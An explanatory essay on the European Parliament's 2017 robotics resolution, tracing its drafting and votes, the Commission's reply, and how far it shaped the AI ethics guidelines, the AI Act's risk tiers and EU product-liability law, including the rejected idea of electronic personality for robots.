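# What the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution contributed to EU AI policy and the AI Act

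## What did the working group propose, and how did the Commission respond?

In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on who pays for damage that robots cause. Parliament also made several dozen other requests, including for a register of advanced robots, a code of ethics for engineers and a new EU agency. The resolution grew out of a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence that Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) had set up two years earlier. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and a new directive on defective products that covers software. The resolution came before both laws, but it is not obvious that it influenced them much.

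### What Parliament can and cannot force

Normally, only the Commission can propose EU laws. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal and decide on it together. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, however, Parliament can, by a majority of all its members, ask the Commission to submit a proposal. The Commission must respond to such a request, called a legislative-initiative resolution, but it may refuse if it gives reasons (Insurance Journal, 2017).

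This is still the case. In March 2026 the Commission answered a similar request about algorithmic management, the use of software to direct people at work, and Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* called the Commission's intentions vague. In its follow-up to another resolution, the European Commission (2026) noted that Parliament "reiterates its demand for full legislative right of initiative". So anything in later EU law that resembles the 2017 resolution is there because either the Commission chose to propose it or Parliament and the Council added it while amending a Commission draft.

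### From the working group to the vote

JURI decided on 20 January 2015 to set up the group, whose main task was to draft civil law rules. The group included members of JURI and three other committees (industry and research, internal market, employment), according to the explanatory statement in the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist, wrote this draft report, dated 31 May 2016, as rapporteur, the member who writes a text and steers it through Parliament.

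Lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, writing in the National Law Review, trace the resolution to RoboLaw, a two-year research project on regulating robotics funded by the EU under its Seventh Framework Programme. The RoboLaw researchers studied four applications where they expected existing law to cause the most trouble: driverless vehicles, robotic prostheses and exoskeletons, surgical robots, and robot companions. They did not try to agree on a definition of a robot, but they compared the four applications and derived five features for sorting robots: autonomy, human-robot interaction, nature, environment and task. Covington's lawyers say Parliament built its own definition of a "smart robot" on these five features.

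The two lists match only loosely. Both include autonomy and the robot's environment, but Parliament added learning from experience and left out the robot's task. The applications match more closely, since the resolution has separate passages on vehicles, care robots, medical robots and the repair of the human body. Neither Delvaux's draft nor the adopted text mentions RoboLaw by name. The resolution plausibly drew on RoboLaw, but the evidence is Covington's statement and the similarities between the texts.

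In June 2016, Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit published an expert study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, which are networked machines that act on the physical world, such as automated cars and drones (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017). The study covered civil liability and risks to employment, privacy and safety. Parliament cited it at the head of the resolution and credited the unit with help on the annexed ethical charter. The charter was already in Delvaux's draft a month before the study came out, so the unit must have helped either before the study was published or with later edits to the charter.

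The draft was bolder than the text Parliament adopted, above all on work. Delvaux wrote that robots might take over a large part of what people now do, and that social security might not remain viable if the basis of taxation stayed the same. She suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, for the purposes of tax and social contributions. In the annex she listed what they would disclose:

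- the number of smart robots in use
- the savings in social security contributions from using robots in place of people
- the share of revenue that came from robotics and AI

She also invited all member states to consider seriously a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

The adopted text was also weaker than the draft in other ways. The draft made strict liability the rule, so a victim would have to prove the damage and its cause, but not that anyone had been careless. Its call for an EU agency became a request to "consider" one. Delvaux had also warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if humanity did not prepare, endanger the survival of the species. The adopted text kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect, which it placed in "the long-term".

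Parltrack, a site that follows Parliament's files, counts 926 amendments in the dossier, including those to other committees' opinions. JURI approved the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*. At that stage the passages on work had survived and grown. The version that went to the full Parliament, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), had a recital (a numbered statement of reasons) proposing that lawmakers examine a tax on the work of robots, or a fee for using them, to support and retrain people who had lost their jobs to robots.

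Members debated the report on 15 February, according to the Polish edition of the official record, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). Delvaux now presented strict liability as one of two options. The other was a "risk management approach", under which the person best able to reduce a risk is liable for it. She asked for a rational debate on basic income, backed by studies, and urged colleagues not to shut it down before it had begun. Michał Boni, a Polish Christian Democrat, thought transition programmes for workers would be a better answer. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian Liberal, said a robot tax would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers elsewhere. Pavel Svoboda, a Czech Christian Democrat, backed the report as a whole but said he would support amendments on basic income and on a special legal status for robots.

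The next day the plenary removed the recital on lost jobs, the robot tax, basic income and the disclosure duties in Delvaux's draft. Parliament instead asked the Commission to analyse "different possible scenarios" and their consequences for social security systems. Insurance Journal reported that the robotics industry welcomed the end of the tax proposal. Delvaux tweeted that she was "disappointed because of the coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017). The speeches support her account of who opposed the proposals, since the resistance to basic income and the tax came from Christian Democrats and Liberals. Members on the left had other complaints. João Pimenta Lopes, a Portuguese member of the left-wing group GUE/NGL, found the treatment of work too narrow and objected to creating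 another EU agency.

Parliament has published two different results for the final vote. Its press release, as reprinted in EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), gives 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. Agence Europe gave the same figures but may have copied them from the press release. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the European Parliament's entry in its public database of procedures, the Legislative Observatory, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The totals also differ, at 604 and 609 votes, so a miscount of abstentions alone doesn't explain the discrepancy. Parliament held 28 roll-call votes on the file that day, and the Observatory's figures may belong to one of the others. The press release's figures are safer to use because they date from the day of the vote.

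Either result was enough to pass the resolution. The main text of the minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), gives no totals but records that the motion needed a qualified majority and passed. Article 225 required a majority of all members, whether or not they were present, which meant 376 votes in the 751-seat Parliament. An abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against. By the press release's figures, the resolution received 20 more votes than it needed.

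### What Parliament asked for

Parliament explained in recital Y that it was right "to start with civil liability issues", given how far the technology had come. The rest of the resolution covers a much wider range of subjects.

**Definition and registration.** Parliament asked the Commission to propose common EU definitions of smart robots and related systems. It offered five characteristics: autonomy gained through sensors or the exchange of data, learning from experience (optional), at least a minor physical support, behaviour that adapts to the environment, and the absence of biological life. Covington's lawyers pointed out that requiring a physical support excludes robots that consist only of software. Parliament also proposed an EU register of advanced robots, covering specific categories where registration was necessary.

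Parliament asked the Commission to consider designating a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence to give public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise.

Parliament wanted a guiding ethical framework based on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, principles familiar from medical ethics. It also wanted humans to keep control of intelligent machines at all times, and said it should always be possible to give the reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects people's lives. The annexed charter consists of a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees and model licences for designers and users.

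On liability, Parliament wanted the law to cover legal questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years. It left the choice between strict liability and risk management to a Commission evaluation. It also listed other options to study, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, "electronic personality" for the most sophisticated robots.

The remaining proposals on work were modest: closer monitoring of job trends, support for digital skills, and strict rules for contact between people and robots in the workplace.

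Parliament invoked Article 225 only to request a directive on civil law rules that followed the recommendations in the annex. The annex covers definitions, the register, liability, access to source code after accidents, and the charter. It says only that the agency, if created, could manage the register, and it doesn't mention job monitoring. On those two points, Parliament was making suggestions to the Commission rather than formally requesting legislation.

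### The Commission's reply

Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, gave the Commission's response in the plenary debate on behalf of Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner. He praised the report, listed the EU laws that already applied to robots, and said that Parliament's proposals needed "broader consultation" and a close study of their effects before anyone could draw conclusions about legislation. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, said he was a little surprised at how reserved the Commission was.

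The Commission's formal reply, SP(2017)310, followed in May. Covington's lawyers, who date it to 16 May 2017, summarised its main points in the National Law Review. The last column of the table is an assessment of how far each answer met the request.

| Parliament's request | The Commission's answer, as Covington's lawyers report it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A law on civil liability | An evaluation of the 1985 directive on defective products was already under way; the Commission would also assess liability regimes based on risk | Deferred |
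| Common definitions of smart robots | The Commission would study the criteria, then decide whether regulation really needed definitions | Deferred |
| An EU agency | Unnecessary; the Commission proposed a high-level advisory body instead | Declined, with a substitute |
| Testing in real conditions | Cross-border corridors for testing connected and automated driving | Accepted for vehicles |
| Technical standards | Research on test protocols and safety certification for robots that work beside people | Accepted |
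| Safe medical and care robots | Agreement on stringent standards; closer monitoring of medical and care robots, some of which fall outside the law on medical devices | Accepted in principle |
| More research money | A larger contribution to SPARC, the EU's public-private robotics programme | Accepted |

The Commission also said it was evaluating the Machinery Directive, and that the evaluation might lead to safety requirements adapted to autonomous robots. Covington's lawyers report no answer on the register, the charter or electronic personality. They also don't mention jobs, an issue on which Moedas had pointed to existing digital skills programmes during the debate.

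Most of what the Commission accepted was already planned or under way. It had included the testing corridors in a communication on the data economy in January 2017, a month before the vote, and SPARC was already running with €700 million of EU money. But the Commission offered the advisory body in direct response to the request for an agency, so this is the clearest example in the reply of something Parliament's resolution prompted.

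The EU had begun to address robotics and AI before the resolution, even if the European Parliament was the first parliament to debate them, as the Christian Democrats announced on the day of the vote in the EPP Group's *AI* (2017). Moedas had been more careful the day before, saying that to his knowledge Parliament would be "one of the first" with a comprehensive position. The EU had already paid for RoboLaw, and its rules on machinery, product safety and personal data applied to robots. Parliament had also passed a resolution on drones in October 2015. On liability, the subject of the request, the Commission was already consulting on autonomous systems and evaluating the 1985 directive when Parliament voted.

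The resolution cannot have caused work that was under way before Parliament adopted it. Delvaux's draft might have, since it dates from May 2016, but neither Moedas in his speech nor Covington's lawyers in their account connected the two. In February 2017 Parliament did add a formal request for legislation specifically on robots. Covington's lawyers observed that the EU had none at the time, only general and sectoral rules that also covered them.

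## Did the resolution shape the ethics guidelines and the AI Act's risk-based approach?

In June 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, made up of 52 independent experts, to write ethics guidelines and advise on policy. The group resembled the advisory body that the Commission had offered Parliament a year earlier in place of an agency. It published its guidelines in April 2019, and the Commission drew on them when it drafted the AI Act. If the 2017 resolution affected the Act, the guidelines are one likely route. One test is whether the later documents cite the resolution. Another is whether their content is similar, though Parliament and the experts could have drawn on the same sources.

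### Who cited the resolution

Eight months after Parliament's vote, the European Council (2017), which brings together the leaders of the member states, invited the Commission to put forward "a European approach to artificial intelligence by early 2018". It named AI and blockchain among the trends that needed "a sense of urgency", and asked for a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. It did not mention the resolution, but said the Estonian prime minister's conclusions from a digital summit in Tallinn three weeks earlier were an excellent basis for further work.

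The European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* in April 2018 in response to an invitation from the European Council. The document cites the 2017 resolution once, as background. After quoting the invitation, the Commission noted that Parliament had made "wide-ranging recommendations on civil law rules on robotics" and that the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, had also issued an opinion. The Commission did not say which recommendations it meant to take up.

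Some passages in the communication resemble the resolution. The Commission wanted developers to build AI so that humans can understand the basis of its actions, and it warned in a footnote that automation may affect how countries finance social protection. Parliament had raised both points, but the Commission did not credit it with either, though it did credit Parliament with a pilot project on "algorithmic awareness", which is not in the resolution. The subject had also shifted by then from smart robots, which Parliament defined as having some physical support, to AI, which the Commission defined to include systems made only of software.

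The Commission was more specific about the sources for the ethics guidelines. It said they would build on the work of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a standing group of academics that advises it, and take inspiration from "other similar efforts". Its examples were a planned study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the Asilomar principles for AI research, a draft declaration from Montréal and a list of principles from a global trade union federation. It did not list the charter annexed to the 2017 resolution.

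Parliament's work does appear in an earlier document, the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The ethics group complained that some countries were already making rules for robots while others had not started. It wrote that this lack of a common approach had prompted Parliament to call for several measures, including a guiding ethical framework, and cited Delvaux's report in a footnote. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, describes the statement in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* as the expert group's first theoretical input. She recalls that a representative of the ethics group presented it at the expert group's first meeting.

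Documents link JURI's report to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) and then to the expert group, but little of the report's content carried through. The EGE used Parliament's call as evidence that Europe needed a framework, but it proposed nine principles of its own, based on the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also objected to one of the resolution's central terms. Parliament had defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control. The EGE thought "autonomy" was "somewhat of a misnomer" for any artefact, because in ethics the word refers to the capacity of persons to set their own rules.

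The documents closest to the AI Act cite a different resolution, which Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020. This second legislative-initiative resolution from JURI covered the ethical aspects of AI, robotics and related technologies, and attached a complete draft regulation. The committee report behind it (European Parliament, 2020), published before the vote, lists the 2017 resolution and the expert group's guidelines among the relevant texts at its start. Such lists are broad, and this one also includes a resolution on language equality in the digital age. But the same committee wrote both reports and plainly saw the second as a continuation of its earlier work.

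The Commission's explanatory memorandum for its April 2021 AI Act proposal starts its account of the political background with the European Council's call of October 2017. Under Parliament's contributions, it lists work from 2020 and 2021, and it says that the proposal takes the October 2020 ethics resolution into account. In the final Act, recital 8 mentions the protection of ethical principles, "as specifically requested by the European Parliament", and its footnote cites the 2020 resolution. Neither passage mentions the 2017 resolution.

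That may have as much to do with politics as with content. In 2019, shortly before becoming Commission President, Ursula von der Leyen promised Parliament that she would answer Article 225 requests with a legislative act. The Commission recalled this promise in the memorandum. The 2017 resolution was also an Article 225 request, but it came two years before the promise, and the Commission had already replied to it.

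Smuha also begins her history of the guidelines with the European Council's invitation and the Commission's response to it. Her account is evidence against a large role for Parliament, since she watched the drafting from the inside. But she was working for the Commission at the time, which could easily have led her to see its own documents as the starting point.

### Did the experts borrow Parliament's principles?

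The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had five principles. The first four have the same names as Parliament's, in the same order, which makes the case for borrowing from the resolution look much stronger.

| The 2017 resolution | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence: robots should act in the best interests of humans | Beneficence: "do good" | No longer a principle |
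| Non-maleficence: robots should not harm a human | Non-maleficence: "do no harm" | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy: people can make an informed, uncoerced decision about how they deal with robots | Autonomy: "preserve human agency" | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice: fair distribution of benefits, and affordable care robots | Justice: "be fair" | Fairness |
| Transparency, as a separate demand: reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects people | Explicability: "operate transparently" | Explicability |

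But the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence said it took its list from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose members had gone through six existing sets of principles and grouped the contents under four headings. The six were the Asilomar principles, the Montréal declaration, a document by the engineers' association IEEE, the European ethicists' statement, a report by a committee of the British House of Lords and the tenets of an industry-backed body called the Partnership on AI. Parliament's charter was not one of them. The expert group traced the four headings to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, from whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* medical students have learned them for decades.

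Parliament's charter doesn't name the textbook, but it clearly draws on medical ethics. It explains non-maleficence with the doctors' rule "first, do no harm", requires informed consent before people interact with machines, and includes a code for research ethics committees. The experts also used medical law as a model, citing the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on biology and medicine, as an earlier case of deriving ethical principles from fundamental rights. Two groups that started from the same textbook could use the same four terms without either having read the other's work.

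Transparency is harder to explain this way, because it isn't one of the textbook's four principles. Parliament asked for it in 2017, and a year later AI4People added explicability to adapt the four principles to AI. But AI4People didn't have to get the idea from Parliament, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, already gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions.

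From their principles the experts derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

Each of these has a counterpart in the resolution. For instance, the European Parliament wanted humans to control intelligent machines and developers to limit the environmental impact of robotics, and its charter has headings for safety, privacy and accountability. But each also has a counterpart in the ethicists' nine principles, which the expert group had from its first meeting. Almost any two long lists of values overlap, so the number of matches is weak evidence that the group drew on the resolution.

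Shared unusual details would be better evidence of influence. The charter has several unusual proposals, including giving robots a model of which actions they can undo and offering a model licence to users as well as designers, but none of them appear in the principles or the requirements. The texts also come close to contradicting each other on one point. Parliament wanted an ethical framework in which decisions follow "a pre-set hierarchy of values", while the experts wrote in their draft that there was "no set way" to resolve conflicts between principles.

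Arguments within the group also helped shape the final list. The experts revised their draft after more than 500 public comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Smuha names beneficence as one of the most controversial points, and says the experts often did not divide by whether they came from industry, academia or civil society. They argued even longer about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can. Parliament had accepted in 2017 that AI might one day surpass human intellect. The experts debated whether to treat such machines as a risk at all until the last hour of their last meeting.

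It is therefore more likely that the resolution and the guidelines both drew on medical ethics and EU fundamental rights than that the experts copied Parliament. Some of the 52 experts may well have read the resolution, but they could have worded the principles as they did without it.

### How the AI Act grades risk

The Act sets stricter duties for more dangerous uses of AI. It prohibits a few practices outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse for unrelated or disproportionate reasons. It allows companies to sell high-risk systems, the next tier down, only if the systems meet set requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a lift or many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its purpose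 is listed in an annex, which includes recruitment, marking exams and assessing people's creditworthiness.

The Act sets lighter duties for chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems, mainly to let people know that they are dealing with AI. It imposes hardly any new obligations on most other uses, such as spam filters. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council also added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

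The resolution's "risk management approach" is a rule about who pays for damage, not an early version of the AI Act's risk-based approach. In paragraphs 53 to 55, the European Parliament offered it as the alternative to strict liability. Under this rule, the person best able to reduce a risk would pay if it led to damage.

If a hospital robot dropped a patient, a court following the risk management approach would ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or someone else could have prevented the fall, and that party would pay. The AI Act applies before the hospital buys the robot, when the manufacturer has to work out whether the system is high-risk and, if so, make it meet the requirements. The Act does not decide who compensates the patient. Similarly, a program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk under the Act even if it never treats anyone unfairly, whereas a liability rule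 applies only after somebody suffers damage.

Liability and accident prevention are connected, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But paragraphs 53 to 55 of the resolution don't sort robots or their uses into classes, and they set no duties that manufacturers must meet before a sale. The Act adds to the confusion by requiring providers of high-risk systems to run a "risk management system", which is a procedure for finding and reducing dangers during a product's life and doesn't settle who is liable.

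The charter called for precautions before any harm occurred. It recommended, for example, that research funders request a risk assessment with every application for robotics funding. But these precautions were voluntary, and although they were meant to be proportionate, the charter did not divide robots into classes with different duties.

The resolution comes closest to the Act's risk tiers in paragraph 2, which asks the Commission for criteria to decide which robots belonged in a proposed register. Some robots would therefore carry a duty that others did not, but Parliament did not say that the criteria should depend on how dangerous a robot was. It had other uses for the register. The annex gives traceability as a purpose, and under one of the liability options, a robot's registration number would also let anyone look up the fund that would pay for damage it caused.

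### Where the tiers came from

EU product-safety law is the most obvious source of the high-risk class. For decades the EU has set essential requirements for machines, toys and other goods, left much of the detail to technical standards, and made manufacturers show that a product complies before they sell it with a CE mark. The AI Act applies the same system to high-risk AI, including the CE mark. Medical devices are also sorted into classes by risk, and the higher classes need outside checks. These rules were all in place before 2017, and the Commission did not need Parliament to prompt it to use them.

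Product safety doesn't explain the AI Act's whole structure. Software that marks exams is unlikely to injure anyone, but the Act classes it as high-risk out of concern for people's rights. The ban on social scoring doesn't look much like a product safety rule either. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies had condemned social scoring in March 2018 as a violation of equality and freedom, and the expert group wrote in its draft that governments should never systematically score citizens. The 2017 resolution has no list of forbidden uses of AI. The closest it comes is a line in the model licence for users, which does not permit them to turn a robot into a weapon.

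The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was also early to suggest that requirements should vary with risk. In December 2018 it called for "a tailored approach", observing that a system recommending songs does not raise the same concerns as one recommending a critical medical treatment. It went further in its June 2019 policy recommendations, where, Smuha reports, it wanted the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect human lives. She reads this as a proposal to turn the guidelines' requirements into binding law. The proposal is much closer to the Act's high-risk class than anything in the resolution, because the duties would apply before harm occurs and depend on what is at stake.

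Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, published the most detailed forerunner of the AI Act's risk-based approach in October 2019. It proposed five levels of regulation, from no special rules for harmless systems to a complete or partial ban on those with an "untenable" potential for harm. One of its two chairs, Christiane Woopen, had also chaired the European ethicists when they wrote their 2018 statement. The European Commission described the German scale in its February 2020 White Paper on AI, a consultation document that set out options for a law.

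The Commission did not adopt the scale at first. The White Paper divided AI into high-risk AI, which would face binding requirements, and everything else, which could carry a voluntary label. As a rule, AI would count as high-risk only if both the sector and the use were risky. By April 2021 the Commission had added prohibited practices and transparency duties, which brought its proposal closer to the German model. By then, more than 1,200 people and organisations had answered the consultation on the White Paper, and the Commission reported that most of them favoured a risk-based approach. Their answers may have encouraged the Commission to keep the idea, but the White Paper already contained it.

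Von der Leyen's pledge to legislate on AI made a law likely but did not include risk tiers, so it explains the AI Act's timing better than its design. Smuha noted in 2019 that the new Commission President intended to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. She took office that December, and the Commission produced a White Paper in that period rather than a legislative proposal.

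Parliament's best claim to have influenced the tiers is its 2020 resolution, adopted six months before the Commission published its proposal. The draft regulation attached to the resolution included a high-risk class and listed the risky sectors and uses in an annex. The Commission's proposal also listed high-risk uses in an annex, replacing the White Paper's general test of sector plus use, and Parliament may have influenced that choice. But the high-risk class itself cannot have come from Parliament, because the Commission had set it out in the White Paper eight months before Parliament voted.

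## What happened to the liability proposals, including legal personality for robots?

The AI Act regulates systems before they reach the market, but Parliament's formal request in 2017 was mainly about compensation after an accident. The Commission made two proposals on this in September 2022. One became the Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The other, the AI Liability Directive, never got past committee in Parliament, and the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. Neither proposal would have made robots legal persons or required anyone to insure them.

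### The gap that Parliament saw

A person injured by a machine can usually get compensation if someone was careless or the product was defective. The European Parliament argued that a robot that learns from experience could cause harm even if nobody was careless and the product had no defect. Its owner might have followed the instructions and its parts might work as designed, but it might still do something that nobody could have foreseen. According to recital AF, the traditional rules would then provide no way to identify who had to pay.

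Parliament overstated the problem when it wrote that the 1985 directive on defective products could cover only a robot's "manufacturing defects". The directive treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whether the cause is poor workmanship, poor design or a missing warning. Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study that JURI had commissioned, pointed out that a producer could be liable for weak safety systems or for telling customers too little about the dangers. She agreed that causes would be harder to establish when a robot taught itself, so in many accidents the victim would have someone to sue but would struggle to prove the claim.

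The options Parliament listed for study included compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would take out, as with car insurance. Another was a fund to pay for damage that no insurance covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users could have limited liability if they contributed to a compensation fund or jointly insured the robot. Parliament also listed electronic personality, which would make the robot itself responsible for compensating for damage it caused.

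Parliament gave more weight to compulsory insurance and a fund than to electronic personality. It called for both in the annex to its request, but the annex doesn't mention electronic personality, which was only an idea for the long run. In paragraph 56, Parliament said that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

### Why robots did not become legal persons

Delvaux's draft of May 2016 had gone further. It proposed electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations" and called for rules on how a machine could be responsible, partly or entirely, for its own acts. Nevejans reviewed this draft and thought the idea of electronic persons unhelpful and inappropriate. She asked whether, if robots had rights, a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. She also warned that the status would blur the line between people and machines. She thought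 insurance, perhaps backed by a fund, would be a far better way to compensate victims.

The adopted text is closer to Nevejans's view. Parliament removed the reference to rights and replaced the passage on a machine's own responsibility with one on the liability of "various actors". It also reversed a rule on sharing liability. Under the draft, everyone else's responsibility fell as a robot became more autonomous, whereas under the final text the trainer's responsibility rises. Nevejans may have persuaded members to make these changes, but they were also considering hundreds of other amendments.

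Once the rights were gone, defenders of electronic personality had a better argument in the comparison with companies. A company has no feelings or consciousness either, but the law treats it as a person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, because that is useful. Similarly, an electronic person could be a legal device for holding money and paying claims, so that a victim would not have to work out which of several firms was to blame.

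Nevejans had anticipated the comparison with companies. A company can act only because human beings represent it. If a human being also represents the robot, she argued, electronic personality is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If nobody does, the law would be treating a machine with no will of its own as a legal actor. Defenders could accept that people represent the robot and still want a separate pot of money for claims. But a robot owns only what its maker or owner gives it, and a victim could claim just as easily from an ordinary insurer or fund. If the robot's pot were too small to cover a claim, its legal personality would protect the maker at the victim's expense.

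In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter against the proposal. They rejected the claim that it would be impossible to prove who was liable for a learning robot's actions, saying it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. They also rejected companies as a model for robots' legal personality, for much the same reason as Nevejans. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the High-Level Expert Group also urged lawmakers not to give AI systems or robots legal personality. It considered this inconsistent with human responsibility and a moral hazard, meaning that people would take less care if they did not bear the losses.

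A separate group of liability experts, also appointed by the Commission, reported in November 2019. They found legal personality unnecessary because even the harm done by fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks for which people or companies can be held responsible. Where it doesn't, they thought it better to give those people and companies new duties than to create a new kind of legal person. They also noted that suing an electronic person would be pointless unless it had its own assets. But they did recommend other ideas that Parliament had listed in 2017: strict liability for operators of some technologies that put the public at significant risk, compulsory insurance in certain cases, and compensation funds for victims of uninsured or unidentified technology.

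Parliament itself dropped electronic personality on 20 October 2020, in a second resolution on liability (2020/2014(INL)), which passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. Parliament, with the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss as rapporteur, considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It also opposed a publicly financed EU compensation scheme to fill gaps in insurance. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, so Parliament never voted on a law to create it.

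### One accident under four sets of rules

Suppose a courier company sends small robots along city pavements. It bought them from a manufacturer that still supplies software updates. Over months of trips, one robot has learned to take corners tightly because this saves time. It hits a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. None of its parts failed, and nobody told it to drive that way.

| Rules | Whom she could sue | What she would have to prove | Is insurance compulsory? |
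|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive | The manufacturer, the importer or the firm whose brand is on the robot | A defect, her injury and the link between them | No |
| Parliament's 2020 draft regulation, never adopted | The courier company, and possibly the firm that runs the robot's software | Her injury and that the robot caused it | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| AI Liability Directive, withdrawn | Whoever was at fault under national law | Her injury, a breach of duty, and that the breach probably affected what the robot did | No |
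| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, the software developer and some others | A defect, her injury and the link, with help where proof is too difficult | No |

Under the 1985 directive, the pedestrian could argue that a robot that learns to clip corners is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive excuses a producer if the defect probably arose after the product left the factory, so the manufacturer could reply that the robot was safe at that point. The directive gives her no right to see the robot's logs. She could sue the courier company only under national law, which often, though not everywhere, requires proof of carelessness.

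In its 2020 draft regulation, Parliament wanted to make the operator liable instead. The operator would be the courier company, together with any firm that kept control of the robot's software and data. If an annex listed such robots as high-risk, the operator would have to carry insurance and could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful or that the robot had acted autonomously. For AI not on the list, the operator would be liable unless it could show that it was not at fault. Parliament capped compensation for high-risk AI at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. Caps make a risk easier to insure, but they are in tension with the 2017 resolution, in which Parliament opposed limiting compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the damage.

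The Commission chose a more modest approach in the AI Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a causal link. Suppose the courier company had ignored an instruction to install a safety update. The pedestrian would have to show that the company ignored the instruction, that this probably affected the robot's route, and that the robot hit her. The court would then presume that the missing update caused the robot's behaviour, unless the company proved otherwise.

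An injured person would have had no claim under the proposed AI Liability Directive if nobody had been careless, which was the situation that had worried Parliament in 2017. The Commission left strict liability for operators and compulsory insurance to a review that would have come years later.

The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with that case much better. Under the directive, software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. The pedestrian could sue the robot's manufacturer and also the developer of its navigation software, if that software was defective. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, she could sue the importer as well. She normally couldn't use the directive against the courier company, unless the company had built the robot or substantially changed it on its own initiative.

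The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the version sent for signature, cover machines that learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Parliament had feared in 2017 that unpredictability would leave victims with nobody to claim from. The directive puts that risk on the manufacturer, which can no longer argue that a robot was safe when sold if the defect lies in software the manufacturer still controls. Manufacturers keep one important defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may keep existing laws that remove this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product.

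The pedestrian would also find it easier to prove her claim. Once she had shown that it was plausible, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the manufacturer refused. The disclosure rule partly meets Parliament's 2017 request for access to source code and input data when needed to investigate accidents. The court would also presume a defect if the robot had obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use, and hitting a pedestrian might qualify. If the technology still made proof excessively difficult, she would need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. She wouldn't have to explain how the AI worked, and the manufacturer could contest any of these presumptions.

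She could recover her medical costs and lost wages, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. But if the robot had blocked a shop's entrance and cost the owner a day's sales, the owner would get nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination aren't covered by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents: companies that sell them under their own brand will have to pay for harm to people, but not for customers' financial losses.

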